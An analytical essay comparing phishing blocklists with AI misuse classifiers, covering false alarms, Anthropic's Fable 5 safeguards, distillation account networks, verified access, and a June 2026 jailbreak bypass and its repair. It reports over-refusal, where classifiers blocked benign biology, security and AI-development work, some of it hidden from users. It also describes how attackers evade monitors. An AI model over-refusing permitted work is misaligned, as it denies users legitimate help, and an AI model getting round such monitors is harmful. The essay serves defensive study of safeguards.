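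Which of two monitors performs better can even depend on the setting. In the same tests, Kimi K3 caught slightly more harmful conversations than another language model, GLM-5.3 Flash, at the 5 percent setting (92.6 against 90.7 percent), but fewer at the 1 percent setting (64.9 against 73.3 percent). A company that chose between them on the 5 percent result would probably have chosen the wrong one for a service that needs the 1 percent setting.

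The percentages also depend on which harmless conversations the testers use. Alfano and colleagues chose difficult ones to set their thresholds. When they ran the probe on 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the 5 percent setting flagged only 0.56 percent of them, and the 1 percent setting flagged 0.09 percent, or three sessions. The latter rate is in the range a real service needs, and at the same setting the probe caught 80 percent of the harmful conversations in the main test. So the probe may be much closer to practical use than one would guess from the 5 percent figure. But the 5 percent setting flagged about 19 percent of the harmless conversations in a small collection from a red-teaming company.

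Some of the apparent false alarms may be labelling errors. Within harmful conversations, the probe flagged 21 percent of the passages labelled harmless, but when the researchers read the flagged passages, many seemed to contain something harmful.

Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. The team had 3,846 harmless conversations for setting its thresholds. At a rate of 0.05 percent, the classifier would flag about two of them, so one flag more or less would change the measured rate by half. Measuring that rate to within about a fifth would take some 200,000 harmless conversations. An AI company has that much traffic, which is a good reason to run a new classifier in the background before switching it on, as Anthropic did, though somebody still has to check which flags were wrong.

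Finally, the share of requests flagged is not the same as the share of sessions flagged. If a classifier flags 0.05 percent of requests at random, a session with 100 requests has about a 5 percent chance of at least one flag. Real flags cluster around certain kinds of work, but an AI agent can easily make hundreds of requests in one session.

### Requests with an innocent reading

Blocklist operators aim for almost no false alarms, and they can get close because a fake bank page almost never has an innocent purpose. Questions about software flaws are often innocent, because the people who repair software need to know about its flaws too. Such requests are called dual-use.

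Anthropic trained the cybersecurity classifiers for its Fable 5 model to distinguish four classes of request.

| Class | Examples | What Anthropic intended |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it, turning a flaw into a working attack | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
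| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Security professionals routinely do high-risk dual-use work. According to Anthropic, legitimate work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and whether they have permission, and the request may not show either. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question in the same words, and one of them is planning an attack. A monitor whose only input is the question has to treat them all alike, so it either blocks 999 innocent people or lets the attacker through. A better classifier wouldn't help, because the company needs evidence about the person. This is one reason to offer verified access to professionals.

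This also makes it unclear what counts as a false alarm. If Fable 5 blocks an authorised tester, the block is correct under Anthropic's rules, so the company could count it as a success even though the tester would call it a mistake. Two companies with identical classifiers could report different false-positive rates because they define false alarms differently.

Whether AI monitors should be as cautious about false alarms as blocklists depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Blocking a request is worthwhile if

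chance that it is harmful × harm that the block prevents > chance that it is harmless × cost of blocking it wrongly.

In the example with 500 flags, the monitor interrupts 27 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops. Almost anyone would accept 27 interruptions to stop an exchange that would have given real help towards a biological weapon, but they probably wouldn't accept them to stop one that would have helped somebody cheat in a video game.

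But the average can look good even when the threshold is badly chosen. Suppose the company lowers the threshold, so that the monitor makes 10,000 flags instead of 500 and catches 19 harmful exchanges instead of 18. The extra 9,500 flags stop one more harmful exchange and cause 9,499 needless interruptions. The company should ask whether those extra flags were worthwhile, which it can't learn from the average over all 10,000.

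The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens after the flag. A wrongful blocklist entry can cut off a business from most of its visitors. A wrongful flag on a single AI request affects one person, who may get a weaker model's answer a few seconds later. That is a reason to accept more false alarms from an AI monitor than from a blocklist, at least where misuse could do severe harm. This reasoning doesn't extend to account bans, because a wrongful ban cuts the person off from the whole service, much as a wrongful listing cuts off a business.

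### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic applied this reasoning on a large scale in June 2026. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5 had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). The older Opus 4.8 handled flagged requests instead, and users were notified. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes flag harmless requests. They triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

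Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. With a wide margin, a request has to look clearly safe to get through, so the classifier misses fewer harmful ones. The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier, because the requests it unlocks are likely to be harmless anyway. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

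In biology, the margin was wide enough to block nearly all queries when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model this way because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. This worked well for most users, who got the model sooner and seldom asked it about biology, but biologists got very little from it.

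Fewer than 5 percent of sessions were flagged on average, but the flags may have been unevenly distributed. If they were all in the tenth of sessions that concerned biology or security, up to half of those sessions would have been flagged.

Users began complaining almost at once. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks "Hello" in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* lists bug reports about blocks on harmless messages and on editing the résumé of an "Application Security Architect". Another user asked Anthropic to allow work on software for managing laboratories that do no research. Such requests use words similar to those in dangerous ones, but the work is different. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, had told Fortune (2026) at the launch that the company expected to block some benign requests at first and was working on improvements.

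Users objected more strongly to a safeguard they couldn't see. Fable 5 also restricted some work on developing advanced AI models, at first without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals. He also quoted the company's reply that hiding the safeguard had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that flagged requests would now visibly go to Opus 4.8.

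Anthropic explained its original choice by saying that people can test a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said a hidden one can be narrower and so cause fewer false alarms. This may well be true, but users can't report false alarms they don't know about, so the company loses one of the best ways to find out how many there are.

False alarms then increased before they declined. After researchers found a way around the safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block it. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, the company acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

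In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe exempt, harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. In the company's own tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The drop was largest for questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

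These improvements came after some customers had begun looking for alternatives. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time.

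Users welcome fewer interventions, but fewer interventions don't by themselves show that a classifier has improved. Raising any classifier's threshold makes it flag less and miss more. To show progress, Anthropic would need to report recall on the same test before and after the change. It says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure. For Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, it reports that internal and external testing found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which is reassuring about the worst failures but doesn't measure recall.

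Part of the September reduction also came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in software, which Fable 5 often refused to do, but it is still not allowed to turn them into working attacks. Some requests that Anthropic used to block deliberately are therefore now allowed. The announcement describes the 60 percent both as a cut in false positives and as a cut in interventions. These are different measures if interventions include correct blocks and blocks made under the old rules.

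Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the latest version, gives no false-alarm rate for Fable 5.2, but its test scores give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. On a test of scientific computing tasks, Fable scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 75.3 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap was larger for version 5.1 on a test of programming tasks, at 55.8 percent for Fable and 60.9 percent for Mythos, but the tests are too different to show a trend.

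Such gaps probably understate how much the most affected users lose. A weaker model may still complete a flagged task and get credit for it, and a test that covers many fields averages the loss across all of them. A security tester whose requests nearly always go to the weaker model loses most of the benefit of paying for the newer one.

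## Reputation: judging the domain or the account

A classifier that reads only a request can't tell an authorised security tester from an intruder who sends the same words. The company may be able to distinguish them by their accounts. It might know that an account belongs to a security firm, has caused no trouble in two years, or shares a payment card with forty accounts the company banned last week.

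An account's reputation combines three kinds of evidence that people tend to run together: past behaviour, verified identity and resemblance to known offenders. Two years without incident is past behaviour. A firm's name, if somebody has checked it, is verified identity. A payment card shared with a known offender is a resemblance, and the account's owner may have done nothing wrong. These kinds of evidence can easily disagree. A hospital that opened an account yesterday may have a verified identity but no past behaviour to judge. A thief who steals a two-year-old account with a clean record takes over both that record and the owner's identity.

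### What gives a domain its reputation

Anti-phishing systems look at a domain's age, its registrar (the company that sold it), the network that hosts it, and whether earlier pages on it were phishing. Oest and colleagues had to keep these signals from affecting the results so that PhishTime would test only the pages. They bought their domains from GoDaddy, a major registrar, let them age for six months, and in most experiments gave every page a previously unused domain. A phisher willing to wait can do the same for a few dollars.

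Hosting is weak evidence because phishers use the same companies as everyone else. Lim and colleagues found that 96.6 percent of the phishing domains whose hosting they analysed were on Amazon's cloud service. Website security certificates don't help much either, since the basic kind proves only that the applicant controls the domain. Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates free, stopped checking applicants against Google's blocklist in early 2019, and Oest's team found that a domain already on a blocklist could still get a certificate.

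A new domain has no reputation, so a defender must either distrust every new business's website or trust every new phishing site. A hijacked domain still has the good reputation it had before the attack. If a phisher breaks into a dentist's ten-year-old website and adds a fake bank page, the site's history makes that page look trustworthy. Blocking the whole domain also blocks the dentist's legitimate pages, but if the blocklist covers only the fake page's address, the phisher can add another page to the same site.

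### When a known bad domain comes back

PhishTime's Experiment D tested how much a domain's history of phishing affects whether blocklists block new pages on it. In four rounds, after its redirection experiment finished, the team put 162 pages back up on the same domains at new addresses and reported them again. These domains had hosted only imitation phishing pages, most of which Google had listed. Yet blocklists blocked only 4.3 percent of the new addresses as soon as they went up.

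| How visitors reached the page | Google's list, first use of the domain | Google's list, second use |
|---|---|---|
| Bitly link | 86.1%, after 2 h 58 min | 97.2%, after 2 h 3 min |
| Link on the team's own domain | 88.9%, after 2 h 48 min | 98.1%, after 2 h 10 min |
| The same, with known crawlers filtered out | 84.3%, after 2 h 43 min | 95.4%, after 2 h 17 min |

Google did better the second time, but it still took over two hours. The domains' past may not explain the improvement, because the pages' code was also unchanged and Google may have learned to recognise it. Microsoft's coverage of the pages fell from about 87 percent to about 70 percent. On phones, Chrome and Safari warned about at most 4.3 percent of the reused pages, compared with up to 25.9 percent the first time. If a domain's bad record mattered much, the Microsoft and phone figures should have risen.

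Real phishers reuse domains too. Of the 183 PayPal phishing sites that blocklists had not listed promptly, at least 42 shared a domain with another phishing site.

### Bought domains and hijacked ones

If a blocklist operator knew that a phisher had bought a domain, it could block the whole domain without hurting anyone else. Lim and colleagues tried to sort 39 months of phishing domains into those that phishers had bought and those they had hijacked. They counted a domain as maliciously registered if it contained a brand's name, imitated one with a misspelling, looked random, or belonged to a batch of similar names registered together. About 66 percent met at least one of these criteria, and the team called the rest compromised.

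The median time from registration to detection was 16.3 days for the maliciously registered domains and 86 days for the compromised ones. Other studies find delays of hours because they measure from the start of the attack or later. Lim and colleagues measure from the domain's registration, which may be long before there is a phishing page to detect. If a phisher hacks the dentist's ten-year-old website and a blocklist catches the fake page within an hour, the delay by this measure is ten years. The two medians are the ages of the domains at detection, so they don't show that compromised sites are harder to catch.

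Half of the supposedly hijacked sites were less than 86 days old when a phishing feed listed them, which is surprisingly young for legitimate websites. Phishers had probably bought many of these domains, and the four tests missed it. The tests would probably also have put PhishTime's own domains, which combined random English words, in the compromised group. That group included 30,672 domains ending in .top, which cost about a dollar each. Lim and colleagues checked 1,000 of the maliciously registered domains by hand, but they report no such check of the compromised group. The true share of domains that phishers bought is probably higher than 66 percent.

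A domain's age is still useful evidence against phishers who use domains soon after registering them. Domains used to imitate the US Postal Service had a median age of 1.4 days at detection, and Lim and colleagues classed 90 percent of them as maliciously registered. A browser that flagged every domain less than two days old would have caught over half of them, but it would also have raised false alarms about new businesses. It would have been much less effective against sites imitating Microsoft, whose domains had a median age of 440 days.

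### How an account can mislead

AI accounts can be new or hijacked too, and they can also have several users at once.

A new account has no history, so the company has to judge it by its first activity. In a September 2026 advisory on Chinese AI companies, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) advise American AI companies to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. That is sensible, although a programmer who subscribes to finish a large project may do the same.

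A stolen account is much like a hijacked domain. The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters criminals in Anthropic's threat report used other customers' API keys, so their requests appeared to come from customers with legitimate histories. A sudden change in the kind of work may reveal the theft. A stolen key is easier to deal with than a hijacked website, because the AI company can cancel the key and leave the customer's account open.

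A shared account combines several people's activity in one history. According to the three agencies, Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. Blocklists have a similar problem with blogging services, where honest bloggers and phishers can have pages under the same domain.

Resold access is the hardest to judge. Resellers, which the agencies call "transfer stations", buy access to American models and pass on requests from customers whom the AI company never sees. Banning a reseller's account may also cut off customers whose only offence was using an unauthorised service. The requests themselves can also be genuine. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that Moonshot and DeepSeek sent their own customers' live conversations through Claude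 and trained on the answers. A monitor reading those conversations would have seen ordinary questions from real people.

### Accounts that work together

The largest known networks of false accounts were used for distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a later letter to US senators about 25,000 more. Anthropic's September figures for Alibaba are larger, but they partly cover the same months.

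| Campaign, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 in total |
| Alibaba, April to June | 25,000 | Nearly 29 million | About 1,160 in total |
| Alibaba, peak day between May and July | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 850 in one day |

An account with 670 exchanges might not look unusual, since a programmer using an AI agent could reach that number in a few days. The requests can look harmless too. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. It became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

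Anthropic linked the accounts mainly by evidence other than the text of the requests. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in identical patterns at coordinated times. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. It also compared network addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

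This method's weakness is that innocent people can share features with offenders. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Those customers would all share the reseller's network addresses and perhaps its payment methods. The number of accounts counted in a campaign therefore depends on which shared features Anthropic treats as proof, and Anthropic has described those features only in general terms. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the US government's allegations as "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

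Some kinds of resemblance are also becoming less useful. Investigators used to treat an operation's sophistication as a clue to who was behind it, since only a skilled group could run a complex attack. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), this clue is no longer reliable because AI lets individuals do work that used to need a team.

Bans didn't end the campaigns. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in its February report, but its September figures include 12.1 million in 14 days of July alone. Moonshot's total went from 3.4 million to more than 23 million in three months. Anthropic may have become better at recognising the traffic, but it also acknowledges that a new account replaces each one it bans.

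### What a new identity costs

How much a ban achieves depends largely on the price of starting again.

| Identity | What it takes to get another |
|---|---|
| New domain | $1 to $12 for the common endings in Lim and colleagues' data |
| Domain with a clean past | The same, plus months of waiting, or a break-in at somebody else's site |
| Ordinary AI account | Contact details and often a payment method; sometimes proof of identity |
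| Verified AI account | An application that passes review, or the theft of an approved user's login |

Price influences which domains phishers register. Domains ending in .tk were free until early 2023, when the company that gave them away stopped. The number of maliciously registered .tk domains in Lim and colleagues' data fell from 10,931 in 2022 to 52 in the first ten months of 2024. But phishers had other cheap options, such as .shop domains at about a dollar each, and the number of those registered maliciously rose from 2,790 to 11,081 over the same period.

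The important figure for an AI account is its price divided by the number of useful answers it gives before the ban. If each account cost $20, not counting any charge for use, the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report would have cost $480,000, or about three cents an exchange. That is cheap for an AI developer. DeepSeek's published training cost for one model was $5.6 million, which the US agencies consider misleadingly low because it leaves out the cost of distillation. Banning each account after 67 exchanges instead of 670 would have raised the cost to 30 cents an exchange, the same effect as a tenfold increase in the account price.

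Neither does much to stop someone who wants one dangerous answer, because that person needs only one account. The company then has to rely on its classifiers or ask for more than $20.

AI companies can also discourage distillation by making answers less useful, so that distillers gain less from each new account. The three agencies advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation. This could be unfair to customers who merely resemble distillers, because they would get worse answers without being told and couldn't appeal. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic said in October that early results from its own safeguards showed distillers getting 90 to 99 percent less data, and that its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases.

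### Verified access

A company can also ask people to prove who they are before letting them do riskier work, which helps with dual-use requests. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this, and Anthropic has published detailed rules for its scheme.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains how security professionals can apply for looser classifiers and more capable models. Anyone can use the ordinary models to find flaws in their own code, but the classifiers may interrupt work such as analysing malware or testing whether a flaw can be exploited. Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days.

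The three access levels are Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only Defense Access. For Specialized Access, Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organisation in depth. Approval covers work on the organisation's own code and systems, and using the model on a customer's systems needs a separate application. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access later.

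A verified account is valuable to a thief, so the programme also restricts how users log in. People with Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys and switch to a phishing-resistant login. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. The ShinyHunters criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks, so a seven-day limit would have forced them to steal at least two more.

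Lim and colleagues recommend identity checks for people who register domains too, but acknowledge that getting so many separate registrars to adopt them would be hard. An AI company can introduce checks on its own service without anyone else's agreement.

### Keeping records

Past behaviour is useful only if the company still has a record of it. A classifier can judge a single exchange without the company storing it, but finding a project spread over many requests means keeping the earlier ones. If a company keeps traffic for 30 days and a user sends one part of a harmful project every two weeks, the records will never contain more than three parts at a time. The company could keep the classifier's scores for longer than the conversations, but the scores may be low if each part looks harmless.

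Anthropic's programme requires customers to let the company retain data, which it uses to look for misuse by approved users. This is a serious request to make of security teams, because their conversations may describe unfixed flaws, and an attacker who stole the records would learn where to break in. Identity checks reduce privacy further by connecting a real name to the requests. Google's standard phishing check does not reduce privacy in these ways.

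Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. How well this protects the public will depend on how much of that data Anthropic's monitors can still read. In the meantime, organisations already exempt from data retention for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can join the programme without having their data kept. Only these organisations can join through Amazon's Bedrock service, which doesn't yet support human review of flags. This is understandable as a temporary arrangement, but it leaves the fewest records of some of the users with the loosest safeguards.

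### People without an institution, and people inside one

Verification favours people who are easy to verify. An independent researcher may be as skilled and honest as anyone at a large firm, but can't get Red Team Access. Organisations can also be refused because of the laws where they operate, because somebody could force them to share their access, or because they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Like the owner of a new domain, these applicants may be turned away without having done anything wrong.

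Anthropic says it wants to reach as many defenders as it responsibly can, and that people don't always need the model itself. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a user can try to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic's scanning tool therefore runs the model in the background and returns only a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The scanner works well for someone who needs to repair a program, but it is much less useful to a researcher who wants to study new methods of attack, and it was initially available only to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. The company has also promised $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

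The opposite problem is an employee of an approved organisation who means harm. Anthropic checks the organisation, whose administrators then choose who gets access, so an insider benefits from a reputation that other people earned. Looser safeguards also let such a person do more damage. Suppose vetting removes nine in ten dangerous users, but those who remain get 90 percent of their harmful requests through instead of 10 percent. Successful misuse per user then falls by only a tenth. In this example, the scheme's main benefit is the legitimate work it unblocks.

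Anthropic's usage rules still apply to approved users, and Anthropic could use the records it retains to catch an insider after the fact. But an insider's requests may closely resemble their colleagues' normal work. The employer may be better able to notice the difference because it knows which systems the employee is supposed to be testing.

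## Adaptation: how attackers and defenders respond to each other

Any of these defences can become less useful once attackers know about it. The common term "arms race" fits only when each side's best move depends on the other side's last one. For example, once crawlers learn to open phishing pages, phishers may put a CAPTCHA in front of them, and defenders then need a new method. If phishers set up twice as many sites just because kits have become cheaper, defenders need more computers and staff, but their methods still work.

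Much of the change in phishing isn't an arms race in this sense. Fake US Postal Service sites made up 11 percent of the addresses that Lee and colleagues tracked, although the brand had never been in the top ten in earlier studies. Phishers had probably found a bait that worked and would have used it whatever the blocklists did. More than a fifth of the phishing kits that Ousat and colleagues collected made no attempt at evasion.

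In a real arms race, a lot depends on how quickly each side can reply. Suppose defenders need *D* hours to block a new trick, and attackers then need *A* hours to find another. The attack works for this share of the time:

share of time = *D* ÷ (*A* + *D*)

If defenders take 8 hours to respond (*D*) and attackers take 2 hours to get round the block (*A*), the attack works 80 percent of the time. Halving the defenders' delay only reduces this to 67 percent. Keeping the 8-hour delay but using a block that takes attackers 32 hours to get round reduces it to 20 percent.

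Attackers can also give up if a new trick would cost more than it earns. A trick that earns $50 an hour and lasts eight hours brings in $400, so replacing it with a similar one is worthwhile at $10 but not at $1,000.

### Changing the page

Phishing sites that changed their appearance over 100 times had a median life of 17 days, against 1.93 hours for sites that changed once. Lee and colleagues found this by comparing screenshots their crawler took every half hour. They saw changes on 71,665 sites, a quarter of those they tracked, and 2,498 of these changed over 100 times. The researchers conclude that changing a page's appearance helps it evade detection.

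But the crawler could only record changes while a site was online. It visited every half hour, so it needed about two days to record 100 changes. A site that went offline after two hours could not have been in the top group, however often its operator changed it.

This limit probably had a large effect, judging by how long the sites lasted. A quarter of the sites with one change lasted no more than 0.48 hours. The figure was 0.97 hours for two changes and 1.45 for three, and it kept rising by about 29 minutes per change, up to 9.18 hours for 19 changes. These are about the shortest times in which the crawler could have seen that many changes. So about a quarter of the sites in each of these groups seem to have looked different at practically every visit, and for them the number of changes only measures how long they stayed up. Some of these changes may have been moving pictures or pages that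 hadn't loaded properly.

It is fairer to compare the top group with other sites that survived for days. Sites that lasted at least 4.5 days, however often they changed, had median lifespans of about 10 days if Google listed them and 11 if it didn't. Seventeen days is still longer, but the difference is much smaller. (The figures for the top group also need some caution. They include a lifespan of 1,440 hours, while the paper elsewhere gives 922 hours as the longest of any site.)

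A better test would take all the sites still online after one day, count their changes during that day, and compare how long they lasted afterwards. Even then, skilled phishers might both change their pages and choose hosting companies that ignore complaints, which would also keep their sites online longer. Changing a page may well help it survive, but these data can't show by how much.

### Changing the address

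There is stronger evidence that moving a page helps attackers. The largest campaigns that Oest and colleagues studied could move to a new address before the old one reached a blocklist, and one used 56 reported addresses in six days. In Lee and colleagues' study, an Instagram campaign changed the address behind its links nine times in 24 hours, or about every 2.7 hours. Google's median delay in listing an address in that study was 5.8 hours, so it would usually have listed an address after the campaign had stopped using it.

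A phisher can make a new folder on a hacked server in seconds, so *A* is close to zero and the attack works nearly all the time, even if defenders get much faster.

Some phishers take precautions before their pages are listed. Eight of the 20 largest campaigns in Oest's data created a separate path for each visitor, which worked only from that visitor's network address. Anyone else who opened a reported path would not have seen the phishing page. The software does this for every visitor, so it isn't a response to a particular move by the defenders.

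Defenders do better if they block something attackers can't replace as easily, such as the whole domain. Ousat and colleagues point out that copying a site to random folders fails once a blocklist covers the root address. But blocking the whole domain is harder to justify when the site is a hacked one.

### Reusing the same code

Phishers save money by copying each other's kits, which gives defenders something stable to recognise. Besides the 126 kits with identical evasion files, Ousat and colleagues found that 276 kits, or 21 percent, had code with the same structure as another kit's. The largest group of similar kits contained 17, found between November 2022 and late February 2023, which imitated banks including Wells Fargo and Bank of America. The messages to victims differed slightly, and some kits had extra pages, but all 17 used the same code to contact the mail servers that received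 the stolen data. Such changes can evade a detector that compares how pages look, but wouldn't evade one that recognised the shared code.

However, this code runs on the attacker's server and never reaches a visitor's browser, so a blocklist's crawler can't search for it and has to rely on what the kit sends out, such as the names of its scripts and images. A hosting company can search for the code on its own machines. The collection also contains only kits that somebody found, and undiscovered kits may be more original.

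Two defences are harder to evade when avoiding one exposes the attacker to the other. Phishers can avoid being recognised by their file names if their pages load images directly from the real company's website, but this makes them visible to Golden Hour, the system that Oest and colleagues used to count victims. If they go back to hosting the images themselves, they escape Golden Hour but have files that a crawler might recognise.

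### What each side learns from a failed attempt

Attackers adapt faster when they can see what failed. A phisher can check whether a page is blocked by opening it in Chrome or looking it up in Google's list through a public interface. Someone misusing an AI model sees a refusal or, on some services, a notice that a weaker model has answered.

| | Phisher | Person misusing an AI service |
|---|---|---|
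| What the attacker learns | Whether the address is on the list | Whether this request got a useful answer |
| How soon | Often hours after launch | Usually within seconds |
| Cost of another try | A new address, often free | A few seconds, and more evidence against the account |
| What the defender learns | The address and page, if it discovers them | The text of every attempt, in order |

The AI user gets much faster feedback, but so does the company. A phisher can check the list without Google learning which site the check concerns. An AI user has to practise on the company's own service, and each failed wording gives the company another example to learn from. (Someone could practise on a downloadable model first, but what works there may not work on the monitored service.)

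Phishers don't always test in private. In the Golden Hour data, Oest and colleagues found that the attackers' probable test visits came disproportionately from countries where the imitated company had few customers. A company that recognised such visits at once would have about an hour, on average, to act before the first victim arrived.

For an AI company, the value of seeing failed attempts depends on whether it acts on them. Suppose each attempt has a chance *s* of getting through, and each failure has a chance *b* of getting the account banned. The chance that the attacker succeeds before a ban is

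*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*)

If one attempt in 100 gets through and nothing happens after a failure, a patient attacker eventually succeeds with a single account. If 5 percent of failures lead to a ban, each account has about a 17 percent chance of success, and the attacker needs six accounts on average. If 20 percent of failures lead to a ban, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and the attacker needs 21 accounts on average. At $20 an account, the average cost rises from $20 to about $120 or $420, which would discourage a bored teenager more than a criminal group. These estimates also apply only if attackers learn nothing from their failures, but learning is their main reason to keep trying.

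Honest users rephrase blocked requests too. If a classifier keeps wrongly blocking a security tester, the tester's retries may look just like an attacker's search for a gap, so a company that quickly bans people for repeated blocked requests will ban some legitimate customers.

### The Fable 5 bypass and its repair

One round of this contest took place publicly in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 on 12 June. The order barred access by foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

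| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Export controls take effect, and Anthropic suspends the model |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. In a very small share of cases, the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the fix, and Anthropic reports that the center found both versions extraordinarily strong.

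The 99 percent is a good result for one known technique, but it doesn't measure how the classifier handles variations that attackers design after seeing the repair. A small remainder can also matter when attackers can easily try again. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Whether that would be dangerous depends on whether the remaining answers lack useful detail, as Anthropic says they do.

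The repair was ready in less than three weeks, and nobody could use the bypass in the meantime because the model was offline. A blocklist operator such as Google can't shut down the web while it improves its crawler. But taking the model offline also cut off honest users, who then faced more false alarms from the new classifier.

### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed about how serious the bypass was. When it suspended the models, Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. It later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes another dispute from the week of the launch, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and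 Anthropic denied that the jailbreak was real.

To give such arguments a common standard, Anthropic published a draft scale after the model's return, on which it had been working with partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of four scores:

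- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth** is how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example if no repair is possible soon, but they can't lower it.

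Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, and no other tool could have found it then, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less serious without being fixed, as other tools gain the same ability. It could also become more serious if it still worked on the company's next, more capable model.

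By this standard, the June bypass would probably rank near the bottom, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, so it would be better if someone else did the scoring. I also worry about the discoverability score, because a technique that takes months of specialist work to find gets a zero. A skilled criminal group might do that work and keep the result secret. Reviewers could raise the level, but only if they knew about the group.

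### Retraining after a few examples

Anthropic's repair followed a more general approach. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argued that companies should stop expecting a classifier to resist every jailbreak and get better at repairing it after the first few succeed.

They tested the idea on six types of jailbreak. After seeing one successful example of each type, a language model wrote 1,000 imitations with different harmful requests, and the team retrained a classifier on them. Attacks of the same types then succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before, and new variants less than 1/15 as often. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, probably in part because the classifier had trained on harmless requests from the same collection that the team used to measure refusals.

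The experiment has two important limits. It assumes that the company notices a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is the discovery problem again. The team also chose the new variants in advance, so the experiment doesn't measure how attackers would respond to the retrained classifier.

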